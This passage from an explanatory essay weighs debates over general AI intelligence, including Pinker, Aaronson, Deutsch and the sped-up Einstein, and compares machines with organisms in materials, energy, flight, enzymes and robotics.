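Alexander replies that such a factor also appears outside humans. He cites studies that found one in rats and primates. He also cites a study by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in which a single factor accounts for about 80 percent of the variation in AI models' scores on tests of subjects from grammar to software engineering. The models that translate best also tend to write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, often without specific training in those skills. Alexander suspects that an AI's intelligence depends on its size and training data much as an animal's depends on its number of neurons.

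These results count against the idea that each mental ability needs its own mechanism. But the models are very similar. Most are neural networks trained on overlapping text, and the larger ones had more of everything. A factor calculated from them is weak evidence about a chess engine or the software in a driverless car. It also can't show how models compare with people, because a model can improve on every test and still be below the human level on some.

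Alexander accepts that today's AIs are better than people at some things and worse at others. He expects that if AI keeps improving, even its weakest abilities will eventually pass ours. That follows only if those abilities don't level off first. He agrees that progress will level off at some point, but sees no good reason to expect this to happen just below the human level. That is a fair reply to anyone who is sure it will, but it gives no reason to think that every ability will level off above the human level.

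The computer scientist Boaz Barak, commenting on Aaronson's blog, offered a definition that avoids the dispute about scales. He defined a "useful general intelligence" as a system that could do above-average work in 80 percent of professions, starting with remote jobs, which leaves out robotics. Pinker had called most definitions of general AI either circular or mystical, and Barak's is neither. An employer could use job trials to test whether a system meets it, although people could still disagree about the list of jobs and the pass mark.

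### From the Go board to the real world

Russell starts his account of generality with a game in which machines already make better decisions than people. He asks which features of the game make it easier than real life, and what would happen if researchers removed them one at a time.

| | Go | The real world |
|---|---|---|
| What the player can see | the whole board | a small part of what matters |
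| Rules | all known in advance | many still to learn |
| Choices at each step | a couple of hundred | every possible combination of muscle movements |
| Length | a couple of hundred moves | years |

A person has about 600 muscles, and Russell supposes that each could act ten times a second. That makes 6,000 small actions a second, or nearly a trillion in the roughly five years it takes to earn a doctorate. Researchers try to find methods that work without one of the simplifying assumptions that hold in Go, rather than moving on to slightly different board games. If they could drop all of these assumptions, and perhaps a couple more, and machines still made decisions as well as they do at Go, the result would be close to a machine that could plan better than a general or a chief executive.

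One system is more general than another if it can handle everything the other can and some problems the other can't. This definition doesn't depend on a single scale. Many pairs of systems won't be comparable in this way, but some will.

Dropping the assumptions is difficult. Pinker pointed out that people react to events in chaotic ways, and that a machine would have to learn about the physical world through experiments. Nobody could plan a trillion muscle movements one by one, either. Russell explained that people instead rely on a vocabulary of larger actions, such as "take a course" or "do a PhD", which they can combine into a plan of a few dozen steps. In 2020 he thought that AI researchers didn't really understand how a machine could acquire and use such a vocabulary. Language models have since learned much of it from human writing, which may be one reason they can attempt so many different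 tasks.

### Specialists and all-rounders

Even if a general machine is possible, Pinker doubts that anyone would want one. In Walker's dialogue between him and Deutsch, he compared it to a machine that could both fly people across the Atlantic and perform brain surgery. He thought it was a mistake to hope that ChatGPT would eventually drive, because driving needs different knowledge from conversation and happens on a different timescale. Kelly similarly argued that a mind built to do everything can't do each thing as well as a specialist, because every design involves trade-offs.

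Such trade-offs are severe for physical machines. Surgical equipment on an airliner would add weight to every flight. Unused knowledge burdens a program less, mainly by taking up memory and computing time, and what the program learns for one task may help with another. A translator who knows some medicine will translate a medical report better. Barak noted in 2022 that the same models were good at completing both text and computer code, which suggested to him that one system could be useful in many professions.

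Deutsch's example of the washing machine shows that specialised devices aren't always better than general ones. But he accepted that this argument applies only to computation. Input and output will always need specialised hardware, so even a fully general program would need one body for washing clothes and another for surgery.

AI systems now combine specialisation and generality. Their chips specialise in the arithmetic that neural networks require, while the model running on them can attempt almost any task involving text and can pass long calculations to a calculator program. A smartphone is a similar compromise. Its camera is worse than a professional one, but people take most of their pictures with it because they already have it with them.

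Deutsch also argued that some problems call for generality. He said that if people in 1900 had been asked how to supply all the electricity that would be wanted in 2000, none of them would have mentioned the properties of the uranium atom. A machine limited to the fields that seemed relevant in 1900 could never have invented nuclear power. People can't list in advance all the knowledge that a hard problem will require, so a machine restricted to such a list will eventually get stuck.

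Pinker replied that he could see why such a machine would need no limits on its knowledge, but not why it would need no limits on its goals. This concedes a lot, because a machine that can use any kind of knowledge to pursue the goals people give it is close to what many people mean by general intelligence, even if it can't choose its own goals. But Deutsch's example doesn't require one machine to do everything. Many human specialists contributed to nuclear power, and many specialised machines might do the same if their results reached the machines that needed them. Most jobs, such as driving a taxi, also rarely require the kind of unexpected knowledge needed to invent nuclear power.

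### Pinker's doubts, checked in 2026

Pinker supported his argument with examples of what AI couldn't do, and several are out of date. In 2020 he said that voice assistants failed to understand phrases like "X without Y", so someone who asked for nearby fast-food restaurants other than McDonald's would get a list of nearby McDonald's. Chatbots now answer such requests routinely. In 2022 he wrote that nobody was using GPT-3 to answer email or to write an article or a legal brief, except to show how well it could fake one. He said this was because GPT-3 was built to continue a text, whereas people use language to express intentions.

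People now use chatbots for all three jobs, though not always wisely. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. The program was unreliable, but lawyers were using it for real work within a year of Pinker's remark.

Pinker also doubted that larger models would stop making the mistakes that critics had found in GPT-3. For example, GPT-3 couldn't work out how many trophies are on a table after someone puts down two and then adds another. Alexander reports that GPT-4 could. He says Pinker noted in 2023 that chatbots still couldn't work out that somebody alive in the morning and in the evening was also alive in the afternoon. By 2026, Alexander could cite an internal OpenAI model that he says had solved a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Even without that claim, which comes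 from OpenAI, the models have improved far more than Pinker expected.

He also argued in 2020 that to cure cancer, an AI would need to learn from 60 million other diseases and their cures, and that no such training data exists. That would be a serious obstacle for a system that learns only from problems paired with correct answers. Language models, however, learn mainly by predicting text, and they can often apply what they learn to questions they were never given answers to. They may still be unable to cure cancer, but the lack of this data isn't enough to show that.

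Russell had some of the same doubts, although he believed that superintelligent AI was coming. In 2020 he said he just smiled when people claimed that making deep-learning systems a thousand times larger would make them more intelligent than humans. He expected progress to stall unless researchers brought back older methods, such as explicit reasoning. So someone could underestimate language models without rejecting general intelligence. The models' success removes much of the evidence Pinker gave for his view, but it doesn't prove the whole view wrong.

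In his 2026 open letter, Pinker kept his claim that any intelligent system solves some problems and not others, and this remains true of today's models. Driverless taxis, for example, still run on software trained for driving, not on ChatGPT. In a passage that Alexander quotes, Pinker adds that any such system is limited by its need for knowledge that it can get only through observation and experiment. No test score refutes that claim, because the limit would apply even to a perfect reasoner.

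### What a thousandfold speed-up buys

Pinker's main reply to Aaronson's sped-up Einstein was that science depends on knowing where to look, and that raw speed is a poor substitute. The number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity. If a theory consists of a series of yes-or-no choices, and a computer has to check every combination, each added choice doubles the number of combinations. Ten added choices multiply it by 1,024, so a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more choices in the same time.

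A hundred two-option choices give about 1.3 × 10³⁰ combinations. A computer checking a billion combinations a second would take 40 trillion years to try them all. A computer a thousand times faster would still take 40 billion years, about three times the age of the universe. But someone who already knew the right answer to 60 of the choices could finish in under 20 minutes on the original computer.

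Aspden replied that a search that runs a thousand times faster finishes a thousand times sooner. That is true, and it would matter a great deal for a search that would otherwise take a century, but it doesn't help when the search is hopeless.

Aaronson answered that Pinker had changed the example. Aaronson's simulated Einstein has Einstein's talent for finding shortcuts and uses it a thousand times faster, rather than checking theories blindly. In the terms of the calculation, it already knows the 60 answers. Aaronson allowed that Einstein might not have achieved much more even with a thousand years at his peak and all of modern knowledge, but he called this a radical claim that nobody should treat as the default.

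Ernest Davis, a computer scientist who has tested language models for failures of common sense, argued that speed wasn't what made Einstein great. He imagined a mediocre scientist of 1910 who rejected relativity and atomic theory. If this man had thought a thousand times faster, he would probably have produced thousands of mediocre papers. Einstein wasn't a thousand times more intelligent than such a man, and the two might have had similar IQ scores. Davis agreed that a faster Einstein might have reached relativity within a week, but didn't think anyone could be confident about what would have come next.

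Davis's argument makes it hard to believe that thinking a thousand times faster would lead to a thousand times as many discoveries. It doesn't refute Aaronson's basic point, because a machine that produced relativity in a week would still be far better at physics than any human. Pinker objected that Einstein was "no Einstein" in many areas, including quantum physics and world affairs. Aaronson had already imagined adding sped-up copies of other people, among them the mathematicians John von Neumann and Srinivasa Ramanujan and the novelist Jane Austen. None of them would be good at everything, but they would cover many of one another's weaknesses, leaving few subjects in which a human could outdo them all.

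### Waiting for experiments

Pinker and Deutsch agree that the sped-up Einstein would still have to wait for evidence. Deutsch applied this point to the idea that an AI could rapidly improve its own hardware, which he considers one of the least plausible parts of the warnings about AI catastrophe. Better hardware requires science, and experiments take time however fast the machine thinks. Kelly coined the term "thinkism" for the belief that a superintelligence could solve problems like nuclear fusion just by thinking about existing results.

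Amdahl's law, which limits how much extra processors can speed up a computation, applies to research too. Suppose a ten-year project is half thinking and half waiting for experiments. A mind that thinks a thousand times faster does the five years of thinking in less than two days, but the waiting still takes five years, so the project goes slightly less than twice as fast. If waiting makes up nine tenths of the project, it still takes about nine years and goes only 11 percent faster. Chollet argued more broadly that when one part of a system improves, another part becomes the bottleneck, and that this is why science has progressed at a fairly steady rate even though the number of scientists has grown exponentially.

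A better thinker can reduce the share of time spent waiting, however, by choosing more informative experiments, running several at once, and learning more from data that others have already collected. Pinker accepts that strokes of genius can speed up discovery. No scientist can shorten a drug trial that has to follow patients for five years, but one who correctly predicts that the drug won't work can skip the trial.

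The amount of waiting also depends on the field. Mateus Araújo, another of Aaronson's commenters, argued that relativity required almost none. Special relativity needed only Newton's mechanics and the theory of electromagnetism, which he dates to 1862, so a superintelligence could have found it 43 years early. General relativity could have followed 53 years early, because the rest was mathematics. But a superintelligence that might have derived relativity in 1862 would have had trouble knowing whether to believe it, because there was little reason to be sure that the new theory of electromagnetism was right. Heinrich Hertz didn't produce the radio waves the theory predicted until the late 1880s.

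Human scientists also have to wait for experiments. On the project that is half waiting, people would take ten years and the machine about five. So the need for experiments is a good argument against a machine suddenly knowing everything, but a weak one against machines becoming better scientists than people. Waiting does reduce the machine's lead, though. On the project that is nine tenths waiting, the machine would finish only a year ahead, and a human team with a faster laboratory could beat it.

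## How do machines and organisms compare part by part?

Muscles and motors both produce power that can be measured in watts, and a laboratory can measure the force that breaks a bone or a steel rod. Intelligence has no agreed units, so comparing parts avoids much of the argument about what to count. Good parts don't guarantee a good robot, because they also have to work together. But if engineers couldn't make even single parts better than those that evolved, there would be little reason to expect them to make better whole bodies.

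### Strong or tough

No known material is the best in strength, toughness, lightness, heat resistance and ease of manufacture, all of which a designer would want in a robot's leg. Materials scientists have studied these trade-offs closely, and their findings suggest an argument against machines that are better in every way. Every robot needs a body, and improving one property of its material will worsen another.

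Pinker made a related remark on the Future of Life Institute's podcast in 2020. Car designers want more than speed, he said, so they also install brakes, a muffler and a catalytic converter. But he was arguing that nobody would build an AI with a single goal, and was not discussing materials.

Strength is the force per unit area that a material can bear before it breaks or permanently changes shape. Toughness is its resistance to the spread of a crack. *Dependably strong and reliably tough*, an article from SCI, a British society for industrial chemistry, illustrates the difference with two pipes. A steel pipe is very strong but snaps under high enough stress, while a copper pipe is much weaker but bends a long way before it breaks.

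Strength and toughness trade off because of what happens at the tip of a crack. Nearly every solid contains small flaws, and any load concentrates there. Soft metal stretches around the tip, which blunts the crack and absorbs energy. Stronger metal stretches less easily, so the stress at the tip stays high and the crack keeps growing. Engineers therefore generally build pressure vessels and airframes from weaker grades of steel and aluminium alloy. Robert Ritchie, a professor of mechanical engineering at Berkeley, told SCI that strength and toughness have traditionally been "mutually exclusive".

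Living things face the same trade-off. Tooth enamel is extremely hard but no tougher than glass, according to *Bioinspired structural materials* (Wegst, Bai and colleagues, 2014). A tooth survives because a softer, tougher layer lies under the enamel.

Nacre, the shiny lining of some seashells, handles the problem better. About 95 percent of it is aragonite, a brittle mineral, in plates less than a thousandth of a millimetre thick. The plates are layered like bricks, with a thin film of organic material as mortar. Under load, they slide slightly over one another, which spreads the stress, and a crack has to wind around them. Wegst and colleagues put nacre's fracture toughness at up to 40 times that of aragonite alone. The energy needed to drive a crack is almost 2,000 times as high.

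Engineers have copied this design. One group froze a mixture of water and alumina powder so that the growing ice pushed the powder into layers, then filled the gaps with acrylic plastic. The product was about as strong as pure alumina but ten times as tough, and around three times as tough as the best nacre. Another group made a metallic glass, an alloy without crystals, that combined the strength of a very strong steel with exceptional toughness. However, it contained a lot of palladium, which is expensive, and nobody could make pieces thicker than about six millimetres.

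These materials show that a clever internal structure can overcome the trade-off between strength and toughness by improving both, although the material then tends to be worse in some other way, such as price or size. Wegst and colleagues say it is uncertain whether manufacturers can scale up the best laboratory examples. So the argument from materials gives good reason to think that any particular machine will have weaknesses, but it doesn't show that an animal will have fewer.

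### Strength per kilogram

A moving part has to carry its own weight, so designers often compare materials by specific strength, which is strength divided by density. It also determines how long a rope of the material could hang before snapping under its own weight. The table gives round textbook values for a steady pull, along the grain for wood and lengthwise for bone. Real samples vary widely.

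| Material | Strength (MPa) | Density (t/m³) | Specific strength (kN·m/kg) | Longest hanging rope (km) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural steel | 400 | 7.8 | 51 | 5 |
| High-strength steel | 1,500 | 7.8 | 190 | 20 |
| Alumina (a ceramic) | 300 | 3.9 | 77 | 8 |
| Carbon fibre | 4,000 | 1.8 | 2,200 | 230 |
| Compact bone | 130 | 2.0 | 65 | 7 |
| Tendon | 100 | 1.1 | 91 | 9 |
| Pine | 100 | 0.5 | 200 | 20 |
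| Spider dragline silk | 1,100 | 1.3 | 850 | 86 |

Structural steel is three times as strong as bone, but bone is slightly stronger per kilogram. Carbon fibre beats every living material on the list, though it loses much of its lead once resin binds the fibres into a solid part. Wegst and colleagues, who plot natural and synthetic materials on the same charts, conclude that many alloys and high-performance ceramics are far stronger and tougher than the best natural materials. They make an exception for silk, which can absorb up to 1,000 megajoules per cubic metre before it breaks.

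Only the area of a hanging rope's cross-section matters, but in a beam the shape of the cross-section matters too, and this favours bulky, light materials. Gibson, Ashby and colleagues (1995) found that woods, palms and bamboo are among the most efficient materials for beams, plates and columns. Suppose a solid square beam of pine has to be as stiff as a steel one of the same length. Pine is about a twentieth as stiff as steel, so the pine beam needs to be 2.1 times as wide and deep. But pine is only about a sixteenth as dense, so the pine beam still weighs less than a third as much.

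Engineers can recover much of this advantage by making steel into hollow tubes, which puts the metal where it resists bending best. A solid beam of carbon fibre and resin, the best engineered material in this comparison, would weigh slightly less than the pine beam but cost many times more, so pine would still be the better choice for building a shed.

Machines have a much clearer lead in heat tolerance. Nickel alloys in jet engines keep their strength at about 1,000 °C, but the collagen in tendon breaks down at around 60 °C. Organisms' materials are easier to make. Wegst and colleagues point out that natural structural materials all form at ambient temperatures from a few cheap ingredients, such as proteins and calcium salts. Steelmaking requires a furnace at about 1,500 °C. Many natural materials also repair themselves, although stronger materials seem to be less able to do so repeatedly.

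### Muscles and motors

A person's muscles can sustain a few tens of watts per kilogram for long periods. Muscles can produce much more power in short bursts, such as the roughly 400 watts per kilogram from a quail's flight muscles during takeoff. In 2015 Siemens announced a 50-kilogram electric aircraft motor that delivered 260 kilowatts continuously, or 5,200 watts per kilogram. That is about 13 times the quail's figure, and the motor can sustain it for as long as it has electricity and cooling.

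Motors also waste less energy than muscles. At best, a muscle turns about a quarter of the energy in its fuel into mechanical work, while a good motor turns over 90 percent of its electricity into work. But generating and delivering that electricity wastes energy too. If a gas-fired power station is 55 percent efficient, the grid and the battery lose 15 percent of its output, and the motor loses 8 percent of what remains, then the motor delivers 0.55 × 0.85 × 0.92, or 43 percent, of the energy in the gas. Its advantage over muscle falls from nearly fourfold to less than twofold.

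These figures leave out some of what muscles do. A muscle can act as a brake or a spring, it warms the body, and it grows stronger with exercise. An electric motor works best when it spins fast with little force, so a robot's leg usually needs gears, which add weight and friction.

### Fat and batteries

Body fat holds about 37 megajoules per kilogram. *Energy efficiency of Airbus Zephyr S* (AI Impacts, 2022) puts the unusually good lithium-ion batteries in the Zephyr, a solar-powered aircraft, at 435 watt-hours per kilogram, or about 1.6 megajoules. Fat therefore stores roughly 24 times as much energy for its weight, mainly because an animal takes the oxygen to burn it from the air, while a lithium-ion battery contains everything its reaction needs.

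Motors waste less energy than muscles, so fat's advantage over batteries is smaller in useful work than in stored energy. A kilogram of fat yields about 9.3 megajoules of work through muscle, which is still six or seven times the 1.4 or so megajoules that a kilogram of battery yields through a motor.

The weight of stored energy matters most in flight. Jenni-Eiermann, a Swiss bird researcher, notes in a review of animal flight that body mass largely determines how much energy flying takes, so carrying fuel increases the energy needed. The bar-tailed godwit, a wading bird, flies from Alaska to New Zealand without landing. Fat can make up half its weight when it sets off, so a 500-gram godwit would carry 250 grams of fat. An electric motor would need about 1.6 kilograms of batteries to do the same work, over three times the weight of the whole bird, and carrying those batteries would take still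 more energy.

Engineers can match fat's energy per kilogram by using fuel instead of batteries. Kerosene holds about 43 megajoules per kilogram, slightly more than fat, and it also reacts with oxygen from the air. Burning it produces heat, noise and exhaust, which airlines accept but a household robot's owner probably wouldn't.

### A square metre of sunlight

Leaves and solar panels both collect energy from sunlight, but manufacturers rate a panel by its electrical output at noon on a clear day, while a farmer counts what a field has stored by the end of the season. To compare them fairly, Blankenship, Tiede and Barber (2011), in *Comparing Photosynthetic and Photovoltaic Efficiencies and Recognizing the Potential for Improvement*, measured both over a whole year and against all the sunlight that arrives. They also imagined using the panel's electricity to split water and store the energy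 as hydrogen, much as a plant stores energy as sugar.

Sunlight delivers about 170 watts to each square metre of ground, averaged over day and night and over the whole planet. A year has 8,760 hours, so each square metre receives about 1,490 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a year (170 W × 8,760 h).

Crops typically store no more than 1 percent of this sunlight, or 15 kWh, in the whole harvest, including stalks and leaves. The solar panels on sale in 2011 converted about 18 percent of bright sunlight into electricity. Their average over a year is about 95 percent of that figure, or 17 percent, because the sun is often low in the sky. A panel therefore delivers 255 kWh. Splitting water to make hydrogen loses a fifth of the electricity, and a poor voltage match between the panel and the equipment can lose another 20 to 30 percent. After these losses, 10 to 11 percent of the sunlight's energy ends up in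 the hydrogen.

| One square metre over a year | Share of sunlight | Energy (kWh) |
|---|---|---|
| Sunlight | 100% | 1,490 |
| Crop, energy stored | at most about 1% | 15 |
| Panel, electricity | 17% | 255 |
| Panel, energy stored as hydrogen | 10–11% | 150–165 |

The panel thus delivers at least 17 times as much energy as the crop, or 10 times as much if the energy has to be stored. Panels have improved since 2011. A good commercial one now converts about 22 percent of bright sunlight, which would raise the yearly output to around 310 kWh.

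Part of the difference is that fields stand bare or grow slowly for much of the year. During their fastest growth, crops store 3.5 to 4.3 percent of the sunlight, within a factor of two or three of the panel making hydrogen. The rest comes from how photosynthesis works. Plants can use only visible light, which carries about half the sun's energy. They also process it in two stages that compete for the same colours. Blankenship and colleagues say this competition cuts efficiency nearly in half, and they suspect that some of the machinery is "legacy biochemistry" from ancestors that didn't photosynthesise. An engineer could tune the two stages to different colours, as the makers of the most efficient solar cells already do.

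Natural selection also does not maximise harvests. A wild plant that spends energy on shading its neighbours may leave more offspring than one that stores as much energy as possible. Blankenship and colleagues therefore expect that breeders and genetic engineers could improve crops substantially. Unless photosynthesis itself is redesigned, however, the theoretical maximum efficiency after known losses is only 4.6 to 6 percent, depending on the type of plant.

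A solar panel can't grow from a seed, repair its own cracks, make its own replacement, or turn carbon from the air into wood, protein and thousands of other compounds. People have to mine and purify the silicon and run the factory. We can at least account for the energy this takes. If making a panel uses as much energy as the panel delivers in two years, and it lasts for 25, its net output is 235 kWh a year, still more than 15 times the crop's. Crops need outside help too, since modern farming uses a lot of fossil fuel.

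The panel's advantage grows when the purpose is mechanical work. With the same losses as before, a motor running on the panel's 255 kWh would do about 200 kWh of work. A horse would do less than 4 kWh, even if it could eat and digest the entire crop and used no energy to stay alive. But the panel doesn't directly produce food, and Blankenship and colleagues warn that the most efficient technology isn't always the best choice when land, water and money are also considered.

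### Birds and aircraft

Flight is the comparison in which evolution seemed to do best, at least until AI Impacts added the Zephyr. A standard way to compare things that move is the cost of transport, the energy used to move a body divided by its weight times the distance travelled:

cost of transport = E / (m × g × d)

Here E is the energy in joules, m the mass in kilograms, g the strength of gravity and d the distance in metres. The units cancel, and a lower number is better. AI Impacts instead reports mass times distance per unit of energy. The cost of transport is 1 divided by the product of 9.81 and that figure.

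The Zephyr's suspiciously good score, which corresponds to a cost of transport of 0.0009, comes from an error in AI Impacts' calculation. AI Impacts divided the flight distance of 56,000 kilometres by the energy in one full charge of the aircraft's 24 kilograms of batteries, about 38 megajoules, although the sun recharged them every day.

The calculation also wrongly gives the length of the flight as 26 days. A footnote to it quotes the US Army as saying that the flight lasted 1,500 hours, or about 62 days. The 26-day flight was the aircraft's maiden flight in 2018, which Airbus (2018) reported as lasting 25 days, 23 hours and 57 minutes. If the Zephyr used one full charge on each of the 62 days, its score falls from 111.7 to about 1.8 kilogram-metres per joule. The true score would be lower still, because the solar cells would also have powered the motors directly during the day.

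| Flyer | Cost of transport |
|---|---|
| Wandering albatross | 0.034–0.073 |
| Airbus Zephyr S, counting one charge a day | at least 0.057 |
| Boeing 747-400 | 0.12–0.26 |
| Monarch butterfly | 0.28–1.6 |
| Wright Flyer | 1.7–4.6 |

With this correction, the Zephyr is no longer evidence that engineers have surpassed evolution at efficient flight. The albatross's lead over the 747 is also uncertain. In *Energy efficiency of wandering albatross flight*, Fernandez (2020) combined an average ground speed of 12 metres per second with an energy use of about 50 watts, then multiplied the result by masses from 5.9 to 12.7 kilograms. This assumes that the heaviest bird uses no more energy than the lightest.

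A bigger problem is that albatrosses are very good at extracting energy from the wind. If the bird's muscles are 25 percent efficient, 50 watts of food energy gives about 12 watts of mechanical power. In still air, an albatross glides roughly 20 metres forward for each metre it drops, so a nine-kilogram bird would need about 53 watts of mechanical power to stay level at that speed. This is over four times what its muscles provide, and the wind has to supply the rest. Without wind, the bird's cost of transport would be about 0.2, roughly the same as the airliner's.

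The butterfly's figures are even less reliable. AI Impacts' *Energy efficiency of monarch butterfly flight* (2020) calls them very rough and says that the few papers behind them are confusing. According to *flights of wonder*, researchers sometimes estimate how monarchs perform by sticking plasticine to dead ones to get the weight and balance right.

The best birds and the best airliners seem to use similar amounts of energy for their weight, although the airliner flies about 20 times as fast as the albatross. In 2020, AI Impacts noted that all the flyers it compared fell within a factor of a hundred on this measure. It took this as some evidence that flight naturally falls in that range, and that more effort wouldn't easily lead to much better results. But the 747 is around 15 times as efficient as the Wright Flyer of 1903, so more effort helped a great deal for most of a century. Further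 gains will probably be smaller, because birds and aircraft both have to push air downwards to stay up.

### Enzymes

Evolution has had many chances to improve enzymes, the proteins that speed up chemical reactions in cells, because many are extremely old and microbes can go through several generations in a day. Some enzymes reach a physical limit, set by how fast they and the molecules they act on drift together through water. BioNumbers' *Enzymes for Which kcat/Km Is Close to the Diffusion-Controlled Limit*, an entry in a Harvard database, puts this limit at 10⁸ to 10⁹ per second for each unit of concentration (one mole per litre). Biochemists say that enzymes near it have "catalytic perfection".

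Most enzymes are far below this ceiling. *The moderately efficient enzyme* (Bar-Even, Noor and colleagues, 2011) collected published measurements for several thousand of them. The average enzyme scored about 10⁵ on the same scale, a thousand to ten thousand times below the ceiling. Even with plenty of molecules to work on, it converted only about ten per second.

Bar-Even and colleagues suggest that natural selection often put little pressure on enzymes to improve, because a faster enzyme doesn't help a cell if another step is holding up the process. In support, they found that enzymes in secondary metabolism, which makes compounds that a cell needs less urgently, are about 30 times slower on average than those in central metabolism. This fits Yudkowsky's view that evolution has come closer to perfection in ATP synthase than in newer parts. Chemistry also limits enzymes, which have trouble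 binding small or oily molecules. Still, Bar-Even and colleagues conclude that evolution, in nature or in the laboratory, could probably make many enzymes more efficient.

However, a low score isn't always a flaw. Rubisco, the enzyme that captures carbon dioxide in leaves, processes only a few molecules a second and sometimes captures oxygen by mistake. Its faster natural versions tend to make that mistake more often. A slow enzyme may therefore be more accurate, and measuring only speed would not show this tradeoff.

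Protein engineers have already surpassed natural proteins on properties they chose to improve. In 2020, researchers at the University of Toulouse and the French company Carbios altered an enzyme from microbes in leaf compost to break down PET, the plastic in drinks bottles. At 72 °C, it broke down 90 percent of a batch within ten hours, outperforming every PET-digesting enzyme reported until then. PET bottles have existed for only a few decades, so microbes have had almost no time to evolve enzymes that digest them. The engineered enzyme works in a heated tank that would kill most organisms, and it didn't have to help a microbe survive.

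In 2025 another team used AI to design proteins from scratch, with many more of the bonds that hold natural proteins together. Pulling them apart took several times the force needed to unfold a section of titin, the protein that acts as a spring in muscle, and they kept their structure after exposure to 150 °C. But a cell needs to take its proteins apart and reuse the pieces, so such stability could be a drawback inside one.

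### Where engineers win

As with the tractor and the ox, machines tend to outperform organisms where engineers can improve one property by sacrificing others. A solar panel, for instance, is made in a factory, so its design doesn't have to include a way to reproduce. This approach doesn't always work. Manufacturers have spent decades trying to store more energy per kilogram in batteries, but fat still stores far more because of its chemistry.

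Organisms compare best with machines where one light part does several jobs. A bone carries loads, stores calcium, houses the marrow that makes blood cells, and mends after a break, and no engineered part does all of that.

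## If the parts are good, why do whole robots still lag behind animals?

Engineers can build frames stronger for their weight than bone and motors more powerful than muscle, yet no robot can follow a goat up a mountain. This is surprising because robots don't have to grow, heal or breed. Tractors don't either, and they outperformed oxen.

Burden, Libby and colleagues (2024), in *Why animals can outrun robots*, looked for an explanation in published measurements of legged animals and robots. They compared range, agility and robustness, meaning how well a runner maintains the other two after an injury, under a load or on different ground. Animals were ahead on all three at every size, whereas a swallow and an airliner each have some advantages over the other.

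Some robots have come close to animals on one measure. HAMR-Jr, which fits on top of a penny, runs about as fast as a cheetah for its size. But it moves poorly sideways or over bumps, according to CU Boulder (2024), while a cockroach can cross gravel, run up a wall and squeeze through a crack.

### Five subsystems

Burden and colleagues then compared the five subsystems a runner needs: a power supply, a frame, actuators (muscles or motors), sensors and a control system. Burden told Nautilus they did this partly because they "didn't want to tear down any particular robot". The table shows their main results.

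| Subsystem | Measure | Which is better |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Energy stored per kilogram | Animals, over 2 times engines and 50 times batteries |
| Power | Sustained power per kilogram | Robots with batteries |
| Power | Speed of refuelling | Robots with petrol tanks, about 10 times |
| Frame | Stiffness for its weight | Robots with carbon fibre, 3 to 5 times |
| Frame | Strength for its weight | Robots with carbon fibre, about 10 times |
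| Actuation | Turning force per kilogram | Animals, 2 to 5 times, unless the motor has suitable gears |
| Actuation | Power per kilogram | Robots with electric motors, 10 times or more |
| Sensing | Faintest detectable signal | About equal for light, robots for strain |
| Sensing | Number of sensors | About equal for light, animals for touch and strain |
| Control | Delay in sending a signal | Robots, at least 1,000 times |
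| Control | Number of neurons and connections | Animals, by a very large factor |

Animals do have some better parts. A person has roughly 200,000 touch receptors and another 50,000 that detect stretching, whereas most robots have a handful of sensors. Brains also have far more neurons than the artificial networks in the comparison, but it isn't clear how many of them an animal needs for running. Some parasitic wasps can fly, feed and find a host with fewer than 400 neurons.

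Burden and colleagues doubt that these differences explain most of the gap. They imagine a cyborg with the best part from every row. It burns fat, has carbon-fibre bones and muscles, and sends its signals electronically. They suspect that engineers couldn't make it as agile or robust as an animal, even in a simulation where the frame never breaks and computing power is almost unlimited. They conclude that the problem must be what they call the challenge of integration, which is that engineers don't know how to combine good parts into a good whole and control the result.

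### Why good parts don't add up

Changing one part of a robot affects the others. A stronger motor is usually heavier, so the leg that carries it needs a stiffer frame, and the joint above needs a stronger motor too. Combining parts can also produce abilities that none of them has alone. Some robots, for instance, have a spring between the motor and the joint. The spring makes the joint harder to position exactly, but it absorbs shocks, and its stretch shows how much force the leg is applying.

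Engineers often discover such effects only after they put the parts together, and they can't try every combination. Ten parts that each come in ten versions give ten billion possible robots, and each robot would still need a program to control it. Choosing the best one is also hard because nobody has a good general measure of agility or robustness.

Burden and colleagues argue for integration by elimination, so their case depends on whether they ruled out every other explanation. Their measures of control cover the speed of the wiring and the number of neurons, but not the quality of the program. A robot with excellent parts that needs better software would look the same in the table as one that needs a new body because its parts don't suit each other.

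The table may also overstate the robots' advantage, because their wins come from different technologies. Batteries deliver more power and petrol stores more energy, but a robot that runs on one doesn't get the advantage of the other. Burden and colleagues chose representative examples rather than averaging all the data, because they found no principled way to weight such different animals and machines. Nobody has built the cyborg, even in simulation. The comparison is good evidence that weak parts aren't the whole problem, but it can't establish how much of the gap is due to design and how much to software, or whether the gap is permanent.

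Later work suggests that both matter. *Breaking speed scaling in quadrupedal robots via Huygens' coupled-pendulum dynamics* (2026) compares the top speeds of four-legged robots and mammals. Most of the robots run about as fast as the strength of their motors would predict, but the paper argues that stronger motors alone won't close the gap with mammals. It says that machine learning has rapidly improved control, but that a robot's physical design still limits what any controller can achieve. It proposes using the body's natural motion to reduce the torque the motors need.

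### A robot built for one game

Integration is easier when a robot has only one job. Sony's robot Ace plays table tennis with a six-jointed arm mounted on a base that slides in two directions instead of legs. Fortune (2026) reports that it sees through nine cameras placed around the court. A separate machine feeds it the ball when it serves.

Mukai, Adodin and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Design for Table Tennis Robot Capable of Beating Professional Players*, explain how they designed the arm. They filmed skilled players and worked out that the racket had to reach 20 metres per second and complete a full stroke every 0.8 seconds. No commercial industrial robot was good enough. They used software to remove unneeded material, which cut the weight of four components from 15.5 to 10.6 kilograms. Because a larger motor adds weight as well as force, they then simulated different motors and gearboxes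 on movements recorded in real games. In the original design, the motor at the second joint came within 6 percent of its limit. With larger motors at two joints and lighter plastic gears at another, the simulated margin rose to 54 percent. They adopted the larger motors but kept the steel gears because they feared that plastic ones would wear out.

In its first official matches, in April 2025, Ace won seven of 13 games against elite players but only one of seven against professionals, according to SlashGear's *Sony's AI Robot Took On Human Table Tennis Pros*. It did much better a year later, winning at least one match against seven of the eight professionals it played between February and April 2026, according to Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026). Mukai and colleagues report eight out of nine, apparently because they count a player who came twice as two people.

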